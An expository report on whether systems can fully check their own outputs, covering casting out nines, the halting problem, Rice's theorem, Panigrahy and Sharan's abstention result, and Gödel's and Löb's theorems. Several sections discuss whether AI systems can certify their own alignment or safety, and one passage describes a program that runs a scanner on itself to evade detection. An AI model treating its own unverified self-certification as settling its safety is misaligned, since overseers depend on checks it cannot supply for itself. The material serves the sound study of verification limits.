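# Can a Complex System Check All of Its Own Outputs? The Limits of Internal Self-Validation

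## What would it mean for a system to check all of its own outputs?

Internal self-validation means that a system checks its outputs with its own resources. The system may be a computer program, a formal theory (a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them), a person or an AI model. An output is anything the system produces that can be correct or incorrect, such as a program's result, a theorem, a stated belief or a language model's answer. All of these systems can check at least some of their outputs. An accountant can add up a column a second time, and a language model can take its own answer as input and produce a verdict on it. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have long asked how much a system can check in this way, and whether any one method could cover all of its outputs, including those about itself.

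Philosophers have asked a form of this question since antiquity. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus presented it as a "wheel": a person needs a criterion to tell true appearances from false ones, but must already be able to tell them apart to choose the criterion. Philosophers now call this the problem of the criterion, and *The Problem of the Criterion* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it from Sextus through Montaigne and Hegel to the twentieth century. The mathematical form is about a hundred years old. In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics as one axiomatic system and then prove, using only very elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, that the system never yields a contradiction. According to *Hilbert's Program* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians take Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1930–31 to show that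 nobody can carry this out. Hilbert also hoped for a method to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") is provable. He and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote in their 1928 textbook that they expected such a method to exist. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it does not, and the textbook's 1938 edition omits that sentence.

### One multiplication and its check

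Someone who multiplies 347 by 28 on paper and gets 9,716 can quickly check the result by casting out nines, a method Indian mathematicians described in the tenth century. The method replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit remains. The number 347 becomes 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, then 1 + 4 = 5, and 28 becomes 10, then 1. Multiplying the two reduced numbers gives 5 × 1 = 5. The answer 9,716 becomes 23, then also 5, so it passes. An answer of 9,816 would have reduced to 6 and failed.

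If the person had swapped the last two digits and written 9,761, the wrong answer would also pass, because its digits still add up to 23, which reduces to 5.

Casting out nines checks a product only by comparing remainders after division by nine. It can use digit sums because ten, a hundred and a thousand are each one more than a multiple of nine, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. A correct product always passes the test, but a wrong one also passes if its error is a multiple of nine, which happens about one time in nine if errors are evenly distributed. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so the test never catches this common mistake.

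A checker is *sound* if everything it approves is correct, and *complete* if it approves everything that is correct. Casting out nines is complete because every correct product passes, but it is not sound because the wrong answer 9,761 also passes. If the check is done properly, a failure proves the product is wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is right.

Whether a checker is sound or complete depends on what it is for. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a tool that looks for dead code, meaning parts of a program that never run. Suppose the tool labels live code as dead. If a compiler uses the tool to delete dead code, the tool is unsound, because the compiler will delete something the program needs. If a programmer uses it for warnings about bad style, the same mistake is a false alarm and makes the tool incomplete.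 Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, writes in his lecture slides that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. The description of casting out nines also changes when it is treated as an error detector. It is then sound but incomplete, because everything it flags is an error but it misses some errors. In this report, "approve" always means "classify as correct", and soundness and completeness describe approvals.

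Casting out nines is also an *internal check*, one that uses only the resources of the system that produced the output. The person who did the multiplication also adds the digits, using the same knowledge of arithmetic. Typing the numbers into a calculator would be an *external check*, one that uses information or machinery from outside the system. Whether a check is internal or external depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When a company uses a second language model to check a first model's answers, the check is external to the first model but internal to the pair.

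Finally, casting out nines is a fixed routine that works on any product of whole numbers, however long. A *general procedure* in this sense is one fixed method meant to give a verdict on every output, not only on a chosen class. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out logicians' stricter notion of a method. An "effective" method consists of finitely many exact instructions. It produces its result in finitely many steps if carried out without mistakes, a person could in principle follow it with pencil and paper, and following it takes no insight or ingenuity. The last condition matters for self-checking because a mathematician who finds an error through insight has checked something but has not supplied a procedure that would find the next error.

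### The claim

The claim at issue is that no internal procedure in a sufficiently complex system gives a correct verdict on every one of the system's outputs.

"Always right" here means both sound and complete. "A verdict on every output" means that the checker never *abstains*, that is, never answers "don't know". The claim would be false without the words "sufficiently complex". Consider a system that outputs only statements that some formula of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. The truth-table method can check every such statement by working out the formula's value for each combination of true and false for its letters, one combination per line. It accepts "A implies A", which is true on every line, and rejects "A and not A", which is true on none. The method is sound and complete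 and never abstains, but a formula with *n* letters needs 2ⁿ lines, so the method soon becomes too slow to use as *n* grows. A system that only multiplies whole numbers can also have all its outputs checked. The person in the example could repeat the long multiplication and compare the results instead of casting out nines.

Very roughly, programs and formal theories are complex enough for the limits on self-checking to apply once their outputs can include claims about arbitrary computations. The exact threshold is technical. Nobody has drawn a comparably sharp line for people and AI models, and arguments that apply the mathematical results to them are sometimes made with too little care.

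The word "every" matters as much as "complex" in the claim, which is that no single procedure judges all of the outputs correctly. For any one output, some procedure does give the right verdict, since either a procedure that approves everything or one that rejects everything will be right about it. For any finite batch of outputs, some table of verdicts is right throughout, whether or not anyone is in a position to write it down. The claim therefore has force only where the number of possible outputs is unlimited.

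The time needed for checking is a separate problem. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider a program of a thousand lines, short by current standards, with a two-way branch every ten lines. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰. At one path per second, testing all of them would take trillions of times the present age of the universe. This makes exhaustive testing infeasible, but it does not bear on whether any procedure could check the program given unlimited time. Symons and Horner also defend a thesis of that stronger kind. They ask for a method that determines whether any piece of software satisfies any specification (a statement of what the software is supposed to do). The method must work without inspiration, finish in finite time, handle several processes running at once, and not grow exponentially with the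 size of the software. They argue that no method finishes in finite time for all cases of interest, although a home thermostat may be simple enough to verify fully. Their thesis covers external as well as internal checks, so it is broader than the claim about internal procedures.

The claim is easy to escape if a checker need only be sound or only complete. A checker that approves nothing is sound because it never approves an incorrect output, like the bank in Meyer's example that stops all fraud by refusing every card transaction. A checker that approves everything is complete, since it approves every correct output. Both are useless because their verdicts do not depend on the output. To get around the claim, a useful checker has to give up some soundness or some completeness, or abstain on some outputs. Engineers mostly prefer to give up completeness, because a missed error usually does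 more harm than a false alarm, but Meyer warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that produces so many false alarms that its useful findings are hard to spot.

A more defensible option is to abstain, which *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) builds into its definitions. An AI system either solves a given instance of a task or abstains, and it is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. If the system is randomized, every answer it has a nonzero probability of giving must be correct. A system that abstains on everything meets this standard, so the important question is how often a system must abstain to stay accurate, and on which questions.

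Yampolskiy (2016) goes further in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, arguing that completely certain verification is impossible even in theory. Any verifier may contain a mistake, so it has to be checked by a second verifier, which has to be checked by a third, and so on without end. If this argument is sound, it also rules out complete certainty in the truth-table method and in a child's check that 2 + 2 = 4. The argument is about how certain anyone can be of a verdict. The claim about general procedures is that their verdicts would not all be right even if the procedures ran exactly as written, so one can accept either claim without the other.

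### Three kinds of output, three obstacles

After examining a piece of software, a language model might produce three sentences: "This program eventually stops, whatever input it receives," "My verdicts on programs are reliable," and "It would be wrong to release this program without warning its users." A general procedure for checking the model's outputs would have to handle all three, and the obstacle is probably different for each.

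The sentence about stopping is a claim about computation, and mathematical claims belong in the same category. The program and the meaning of "stop" determine the right answer, regardless of what anyone thinks. The obstacle, if there is one, is that no algorithm gets the right answer for every program. Some programs are still easy to check, and a good checker may handle a great many of them.

When a system says that its outputs are reliable, it makes a claim about itself. That claim may well be definitely true or false, and the obvious way to find out is to compare the system's verdicts with the facts and count how many are right. But the system can only access the facts through the same faculties whose reliability is in question, so the only evidence available to it is circular. Yampolskiy describes a "self-verifier", a program meant to certify its own correctness, in which a fault leads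 the program to certify itself wrongly. Someone who has only the certificate cannot tell this program from a sound one. Panigrahy and Sharan formally separate accuracy from trust by defining a *trusted* system as one that its users assume to be accurate. A system may be accurate even though no existing test or proof can establish that it is, and users may trust an inaccurate system because their evidence is incomplete.

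The sentence about releasing the program is a value judgment, a claim that something is good, right or worth choosing. Checking it may be difficult from the start because there is no agreed standard to check it against. In software, correctness means satisfying a specification, which somebody has to write. Meyer, discussing only dead code and credit cards, calls the decision about which cases count as desirable "human and subjective". Checking can proceed once that decision is made, but in a moral disagreement the decision is often what people dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael DePaul poses the problem of the criterion for morality as two questions: which of our actions are right, and what are the criteria of right action? Even if a checker applied one set of criteria perfectly, it would give a person who rejects those criteria no reason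 to accept its verdicts. This is true whether or not there are moral facts, which philosophers disagree about.

These kinds of output overlap. When the system is a program, the sentence "my verdicts are reliable" is also a claim about what a program does, so checking it may face the lack of an algorithm as well as circular evidence. A value judgment usually depends on facts, and whether software should be released without a warning may depend partly on whether it ever halts. But an argument that establishes one obstacle does not establish the others. A theorem about programs that never halt does not show that a person's moral judgments cannot be checked. Similarly, a perfect list of the programs that do halt would not help the model much in deciding about the release if users disagreed about what they were owed.

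## Why can no program check every claim about programs?

A short program can go through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no such case exists, so the program never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it eventually *halts*, or stops, would have given the answer without any number theory. Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

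Running a program is not a reliable way to find out whether it halts. Someone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it stop, but a program still running after a billion steps may halt at the next step or never, and an observer cannot tell which.

### The halting argument

The usual modern proof assumes that a perfect halting checker, H, exists and uses it to write a program that H gets wrong. Given the text of a program and an input, H always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt". The input can be any text, including the text of a program. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

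1. Write a new program, D, which takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D first runs H to find out whether P halts when P receives its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", D stops at once.
4. Now run D on its own text. H has to give a verdict on D running on D.
5. If the verdict is "halts", D loops forever. If the verdict is "does not halt", D stops. The verdict is wrong either way.

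Anyone who had H could write D in a few minutes, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be pictured as an endless table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. D does the opposite of what the diagonal records, so it differs from the program in every row in at least one cell. But D is a program, so it should have a row.

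The argument applies to any H that follows an algorithm, whether H is part of the system whose programs it checks or a separate machine that another company built. No such H can give the correct answer for every program, so the halting result rules out general external checks as well as internal ones.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

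The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose a checker could tell which programs correctly add two numbers. To find out whether some program P halts on some input, one can write a second program that runs P on that input, discards the result, and then adds two numbers. The second program adds correctly if P halts and never reaches the addition if P doesn't. The checker would therefore decide halting, which is impossible. The same construction works for any property that a program with no output lacks. If such a program has the property, the construction works for the opposite property.

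Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of several dozen such results, recommend Rice's theorem as a tool for finding the limits of AI, "within its assumptions". The theorem applies only to *semantic properties*, in the strict sense of properties that depend on a program's outputs alone. This excludes properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which a compiler can easily tell. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the similar example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Some properties of a program's behaviour are also excluded. Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a thousand steps on the input 0 by running it for a thousand steps. Rice's theorem does not apply to this property because two programs with exactly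 the same outputs may differ in speed.

Safety becomes a property of this kind only when someone defines it as one. Gumbau Mezquita does this by defining an "alignment property" as a set of functions that count as safe. Rice's theorem limits how well an algorithm can check programs against that set, but it has no bearing on whether the set contains the right functions.

### A checker that may answer "don't know"

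Turing and Rice ruled out checkers that always give a verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan ask what a checker can still do if it may abstain. Their main task is to tell whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning it halts on every input. Their system, A, may output "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

As before, A is accurate if it is never wrong when it gives an answer, and people trust A if they assume it is accurate. A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can prove the answer to an instance of the task, the system has a nonzero probability of solving that instance. This standard is demanding because a system fails it if there is even one provable instance it never solves. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once.

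The proof is easiest to follow when A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. We can write a program G that runs A on G's own text (programmers have standard techniques for giving a program access to its text). If A outputs "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop. On any other output, G stops. The answer "well-behaved" would therefore be false, because G would loop. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, because G would stop, which makes it well-behaved. An accurate A can therefore only output "don't know".

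A real system might make random choices or run forever on some questions, so a program that calls it could get stuck. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore replace the call with a *trace*, a step-by-step record of one run of A. Their program G takes a program P and a trace T, and checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P. This check always finishes because T is finite. If T is not valid or does not end in approval, G returns 0. Otherwise, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front.

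If A is accurate, G halts on every input. The only step that could go on forever is running P, and G reaches that step only when it has a genuine trace of A approving P, in which case P halts on every input. Suppose A approved G. Someone could then give G its own text and the trace of that approval as input. G would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. Instead, G would keep calling itself on the same input and never finish, so the approval would be false.

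An accurate A therefore never approves G, since even one approving run would supply the trace. It cannot reject G either, because G is well-behaved, so it must abstain or run forever without answering. An inaccurate system can approve G, but its verdict is then wrong.

The proof that G is well-behaved assumes only that A is accurate. People who trust A already assume this, so they can prove in a few lines an answer that A can never give. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A falls short of human-level reasoning.

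The human advantage here is narrower than the name suggests. The proof is conditional on A's accuracy, and people who trust an inaccurate system may use it to "prove" that a program halts when it does not. A second AI system that assumed the accuracy of the first could also give the correct verdict on G. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorems that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove. Critics of that argument reply that people cannot be certain of the soundness of their own reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that people who trust an accurate system can solve something that the system cannot. (Whether a formal theory can adopt the assumption of its own soundness is a question for the theorems of Gödel and Löb.)

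The result carries over to other tasks, such as planning. A program runs through a series of states, with one permitted move from each to the next, so whether it halts is a planning problem with halting as the goal. An accurate and trusted planner must therefore answer "don't know" to some planning problem, even though there is a short proof that no plan for it succeeds.

The argument also applies to other properties of programs, much as Rice's theorem extends Turing's. The program runs A on itself. If A classifies it as having the property, the program behaves like one that lacks it, and otherwise it behaves like one that has it. Panigrahy and Sharan apply this to "harmless" programs, which never enter any state on a list of harmful states fixed in advance. They need to assume that A always finishes and that running A does not by itself determine whether a program is harmless. If A entered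 harmful states whenever it ran, any program that called A would be harmful, and A could correctly reject it.

### Deadlines and probabilities

The versions so far concern programs that might run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a finite version, with a time limit of T steps, say a trillion. Their proof uses a program that runs A to check whether this same program halts within T steps. If A outputs "does not halt in the given time limit", the program stops at once. On any other output, it loops forever.

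Suppose A outputs "does not halt in the given time limit" after a million steps. The program then halts a few steps later, well inside the limit, so the output is false. If A instead outputs that the program does halt in time, the program loops, so that output is false too. An accurate A that runs for at most T − c steps must therefore abstain, where c is the small fixed number of steps that the program needs besides running A. People who trust A to be accurate can again prove that the program does not halt within T steps. Their proof does not get longer when T increases from a thousand to a trillion.

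An algorithm can always answer a question of this kind by running the program up to the limit and observing what happens. The theorem shows that an accurate checker has no shortcut for this particular program. Panigrahy and Sharan restate the result for networks. For any size T, there is a network of that size with no route from one given point to another. A short proof shows that there is no route, but an accurate and trusted system must abstain from answering unless it runs for about T steps.

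A checker may not avoid these limits by settling for probabilities instead of certainty. Panigrahy and Sharan allow for probabilistic answers by defining calibration with a tolerance of 0.25. If A outputs "halts" in 60% of its runs on a program, the program's own probability of halting must lie between 0.35 and 0.85. The same goes for "does not halt". This match must hold for every program separately, which is much harder to achieve than the usual kind of calibration, where about 70% of all the claims to which someone gives 70% are true and errors on some claims can balance errors on others.

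The program that defeats a calibrated checker A runs A on its own code many times and compares how often A outputs "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. It continues until a statistical procedure identifies which is more frequent, with at most a 1% chance of error. The program then loops forever if "halts" is more frequent than heads and stops if it is less frequent.

Let p be the probability that A outputs "halts". If p is above 0.5, the program almost certainly loops. If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. If p is exactly 0.5, the comparison rarely finishes, and the program halts with probability at most 0.1. In all three cases, the program's probability of halting differs from p by more than 0.25, so A is not calibrated. The only remaining value is p = 0, for which the program halts with probability at least 0.99 but A never outputs "halts".

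Panigrahy and Sharan state the theorem more strongly, claiming that A abstains with probability 1. Their proof does not quite establish this, because a system that output "does not halt" in 20% of its runs and abstained in the rest would still be within the tolerance. That system would never give the right answer, so the main point still holds.

### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem establishes that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of program behaviour for all programs. People often confuse this with the claim that a given system cannot check a given output, which the theorem does not establish. For example, if a program prints "this program halts" and then stops, the printed claim about its own behaviour is true, and a simple checker can confirm it.

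Panigrahy and Sharan take any accurate system, A, and construct from it a program that A cannot judge. Their proof does not show that a single program defeats every accurate checker. Developers could extend A into a new system, A′, that gives the right verdict on that program. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the same construction then yields a new program that A′ cannot judge.

Several recent authors claim to have proved that AI systems cannot certify themselves, but parts of their arguments treat a limit on checking all programs as if it were a limit on checking one. In *The Relativity of AGI*, an unreviewed preprint, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as sufficiently good performance relative to a stated range of tasks and a stated budget of time, memory and other resources. Majumdar argues that no computable procedure, including one the agent itself carries out,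 can soundly and completely certify that an agent meets this definition. The paper concludes that schemes in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself and certifies its own general intelligence are "ill-posed".

Rice's theorem does not support this conclusion by itself. At most it shows that no procedure sorts all possible agents correctly. An agent that certifies itself has to judge only one agent, and it may be right and even have a proof. The theorem may not apply at all, since it covers only properties of a program's outputs, and the time and memory an agent uses are not among them. Majumdar does not rely on Rice alone, but also appeals to the work of Gödel and the logician Alfred Tarski on what formal theories can express about themselves.

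*No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, which the technology entrepreneur Spivack published on his own website, presents a "Self-Trust Incompleteness Theorem." It states that no system able to represent its own computations can contain a procedure that correctly certifies, in every case, a property of what systems do. Spivack reports that a computer has checked the proof, and such a check is good evidence that the theorem follows from its definitions. But he also says that the theorem reduces to the undecidability of halting, so on his account it adds nothing to what Rice's theorem already shows about what algorithms can do.

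Spivack also draws conclusions that the theorem does not support. He argues that an AI system's report that it is aligned (that its aims match what people want from it) is no evidence of alignment. There may be good reasons to distrust such reports, but the lack of a perfect procedure is not one of them. Casting out nines is also imperfect, yet a pass is still weak evidence that a product is right. He also writes that the theorem does not constrain external verification, but the halting result, to which he reduces the theorem, applies to every algorithm wherever it runs.

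Gumbau Mezquita, in another unreviewed preprint, considers systems that rewrite their own code. He proves that, for certain ways of rewriting, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. He accurately describes this as Rice's theorem "applied one level up". He then wrongly infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. For example, a heating controller might rewrite itself twice a year, switching between a summer program and a winter program. If engineers have proved both programs safe, they can certify the controller permanently, even though it never stops changing.

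Of these recent papers, Panigrahy and Sharan's adds the most to Rice's theorem. It was reviewed and appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. It covers checkers that can abstain, identifies the program on which each must abstain, and gives a version of the result with a deadline. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is a useful guide to older claims because its table marks which results have rigorous proofs, including Rice's theorem and the undecidability of halting. Brcic and Yampolskiy claim only a proof sketch for their own new result, on the limited self-awareness of agents.

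### Where does "sufficiently complex" begin?

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to any class of programs that includes every possible algorithm. Computer scientists call a programming language *Turing-complete* if one can write every algorithm in it, and Symons and Horner note that all modern general-purpose languages are. The threshold is low and has little to do with intelligence. The software that runs programs in an ordinary programming language can compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Gumbau Mezquita, however, places the threshold between narrow AI, which he associates with simpler forms of mathematics that an algorithm can decide, and general AI, which must be able to compute anything computable.

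Symons and Horner argue that nobody could fully verify software that has to do arithmetic, even if the halting problem were solvable. They use a theorem of logic, due to Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, which implies that infinitely many different mathematical structures satisfy the usual axioms of arithmetic. If a verifier has to compare the software with each structure in a separate step, and each step takes some minimum time, the work never ends. The weak point is the assumption that each structure needs its own step. A proof from the axioms holds in all the structures at once, just as a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers infinitely many sums.

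The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without new input for 2ⁿ steps and has not stopped, it must have been in some state twice. The same state always leads to the same next state, so the machine will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore decide whether the machine halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps. The checker needs room for a copy of the machine's state and a counter that goes up to 2ⁿ. This is more memory than the machine has, so a larger machine can use this method on a smaller one, but no machine can use it on itself.

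According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can avoid this limit by building only AI systems that run on finite domains and are certain to halt, because someone can in principle check each such system exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An exhaustive search can determine whether a statement of first-order logic is true of one finite structure, such as a particular hardware configuration. But the theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true of all finite structures.

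This result also follows from the halting problem. For any machine, one can write a logical statement that describes a run from the first step to the last, laid out on a grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell which statements are true of all finite structures could also tell whether this description is false of all of them, and so whether the machine runs forever.

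The two sides want different guarantees. Gumbau Mezquita asks for one that covers any configuration a self-modifying system might move to next, however large. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can provide this for every specification. But if the hardware has a known maximum memory, every later version of the system must fit into it, so the number of configurations is finite and checking them all is possible in principle. His reply therefore does not refute the position he attributes to Melo and colleagues on this point.

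The finite limit makes checking possible here, and requiring only that programs halt would not be enough. For any program P, we can write a second program that takes a number k, runs P for k steps, and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always halts, and it outputs 0 for every k exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every such program, whether it always outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

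Gumbau Mezquita's other objection is that even one finite system may take too long to check. He writes that for some specifications no method is faster than exponential, provided that P and PSPACE, two standard classes of problems, are different. But this assumption rules out only methods whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It doesn't rule out methods that are slower than those but still faster than exponential.

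### Counting paths

Checking every case is still impractical. A program of only a few thousand lines may have 300 independent two-way branches, which give it 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has the same number of possible states.

Faster testing does not help much. Symons and Horner suppose that each test of their smaller program, which has a hundred branches, takes only as long as light takes to travel one metre. Testing every path would still take about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Adding computers shortens the work only in proportion to their number. A trillion computers sharing 2 × 10⁹⁰ paths would still have to test 2 × 10⁷⁸ each.

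But these numbers apply to methods that go through the paths one at a time, and a checker may be able to reason about many paths together. Suppose each of the 300 branches adds either 1 or 2 to a total that starts at zero. We can tell without running any path that the final total must lie between 300 and 600. Symons and Horner report that model checkers, which compare a system's possible states with a specification, have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. Such methods exploit regularities in the system. The deadline version of Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that for every accurate checker there is some program on which it has no such shortcut, even if a short proof of the answer exists.

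### Do the exceptions matter?

An engineer may object that these are all worst cases, since nobody writes ordinary software that runs its own checker and then does the opposite of the verdict. Symons and Horner observe that engineers in effect leave such self-referential tasks aside. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances, but they reply that Gödel's and Turing's results were also about worst cases and still showed the limits of what is possible in mathematics and computing. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that call the AI system checking them may become plausible when such systems have general-purpose capabilities.

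The objection is right about most everyday software, but some difficult programs are not self-referential, such as one that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Any checker that always finishes and is never wrong must also abstain on infinitely many programs. If it abstained on only a thousand, someone could in principle add a table of the thousand right answers and create a perfect halting checker, which cannot exist.

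None of the theorems gives the proportion of hard cases among the programs people actually write. An accurate checker might abstain on one useful program in a million or on half of them, and only experience with real software can show which.

Computer security gives the strongest reason to take self-reference seriously. An attacker with a copy of a company's scanner can write a program that runs the scanner on its own code and attacks only if it passes. No scanner that always finishes can be right about every program of this kind. A company can still protect itself by blocking everything its scanner does not approve, but it will also block some harmless programs.

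## Can a formal theory prove that what it proves is true?

Panigrahy and Sharan showed that people who assume a checker is accurate can prove facts about programs that the checker can never output. One remedy would be to give the checker the same assumption. For a formal theory, this assumption is a *reflection principle*, the statement that whatever the theory proves is true. Results published by Gödel in 1931 and the logician Martin Löb in 1955 show how little of this principle a consistent theory can prove about itself.

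The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms. An algorithm can still check whether a given formula is one of them. Mathematicians can carry out most ordinary number theory in PA.

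### How arithmetic describes proofs

PA's formulas are about numbers, whereas proofs are made of symbols. Gödel connected the two by giving every string of symbols a number. Suppose "0" has code 1, "=" has code 2 and "1" has code 3. The codes of a formula's symbols, taken in order, become the exponents of the primes 2, 3 and 5. The formula 0 = 0 then gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and 0 = 1 gets 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250. This turns facts about symbols into facts about division. For example, the second symbol of a formula is "=" exactly when the formula's number is divisible by 9 but not by 27.

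A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. Numbers can encode both formulas and whole proofs. Because checking a proof is mechanical, PA's language has a formula Proof(p, x), which holds when p encodes a proof of the formula with number x. Logicians write □P for the sentence "there is a number p that encodes a proof of P", which expresses that PA proves P. The sentence Con(PA) expresses that PA is consistent by stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Ruling out a proof of this one false equation is enough, because in classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

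### Gödel's second theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory T cannot prove its own consistency, Con(T), if T is consistent, has axioms an algorithm can recognize, and contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. The condition on axioms excludes, for example, the theory whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic. That theory is complete, but no algorithm can check proofs in it.

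The formula for provability also has to behave like provability. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists the three usual requirements, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- D2: PA proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
- D3: PA proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because a calculation in PA can confirm any particular proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of P to a proof of P → Q gives a proof of Q. D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of PA.

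Grobner gives a simple example of a formula that fails the conditions. Define "provable*" as "provable, and different from the formula 0 = 1". PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*, but this is true by definition and has no bearing on whether PA is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses a sentence about its own provability. For any sentence P, Gödel's method supplies a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P, much as a programmer can write a program with access to its own text. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of these lines:

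1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, which is D3.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □P → P, which is the assumption.
8. □L → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

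Gödel's second theorem follows if we take 0 = 1 as P. Suppose PA proved Con(PA), the sentence that 0 = 1 has no proof in PA. Then PA would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves P, then P" only when it already proves P, which makes the conditional useless for self-checking. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still unproved. A mathematician who showed in PA that any PA proof of the conjecture would be correct could also prove the conjecture itself. In 1977, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a true statement about colourings of finite sets that PA does not prove, so PA also doesn't prove that any PA proof of it would be correct.

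The difficulty lies in the words "there is a proof". For any particular number n and sentence P, PA does prove "if n encodes a proof of P, then P". Gödel noticed this in 1938, and *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) calls it explicit reflection. A calculation settles whether n encodes a proof of P. If it does, PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA proves that too, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false. PA can therefore confirm any proof that someone writes down, but it cannot prove that all its proofs have true conclusions.

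### Truth has no formula

The reflection principle cannot be written in PA's language as the single sentence "for every x, if PA proves formula x, then formula x is true". Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula in that language expresses "formula x is true". If there were a formula True such that every sentence P was equivalent to True(P), Gödel's method would give a sentence K equivalent to "K is not true". But K would also be equivalent to "K is true", which is a contradiction.

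A formula of arithmetic can define which sentences Peano arithmetic (PA) proves, but no such formula can define which arithmetical sentences are true. The provable sentences and the true ones are therefore different sets, so PA either proves something false or leaves some truth unproved.

Logicians therefore write the reflection principle as an infinite list, with one sentence □P → P for each P. They can also define truth in stages. For every n, a formula Trₙ defines truth for sentences up to complexity n, where complexity is roughly the number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". PA proves that each formula has the properties a truth definition needs, but none covers sentences of every complexity. A richer language can define truth for all of arithmetic, but by Tarski's argument it can't define truth for its own sentences.

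### What would a consistency proof be worth?

If PA proved Con(PA), someone who doubted PA would have no reason to be reassured, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. Such a proof would in fact show that PA is inconsistent because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA).

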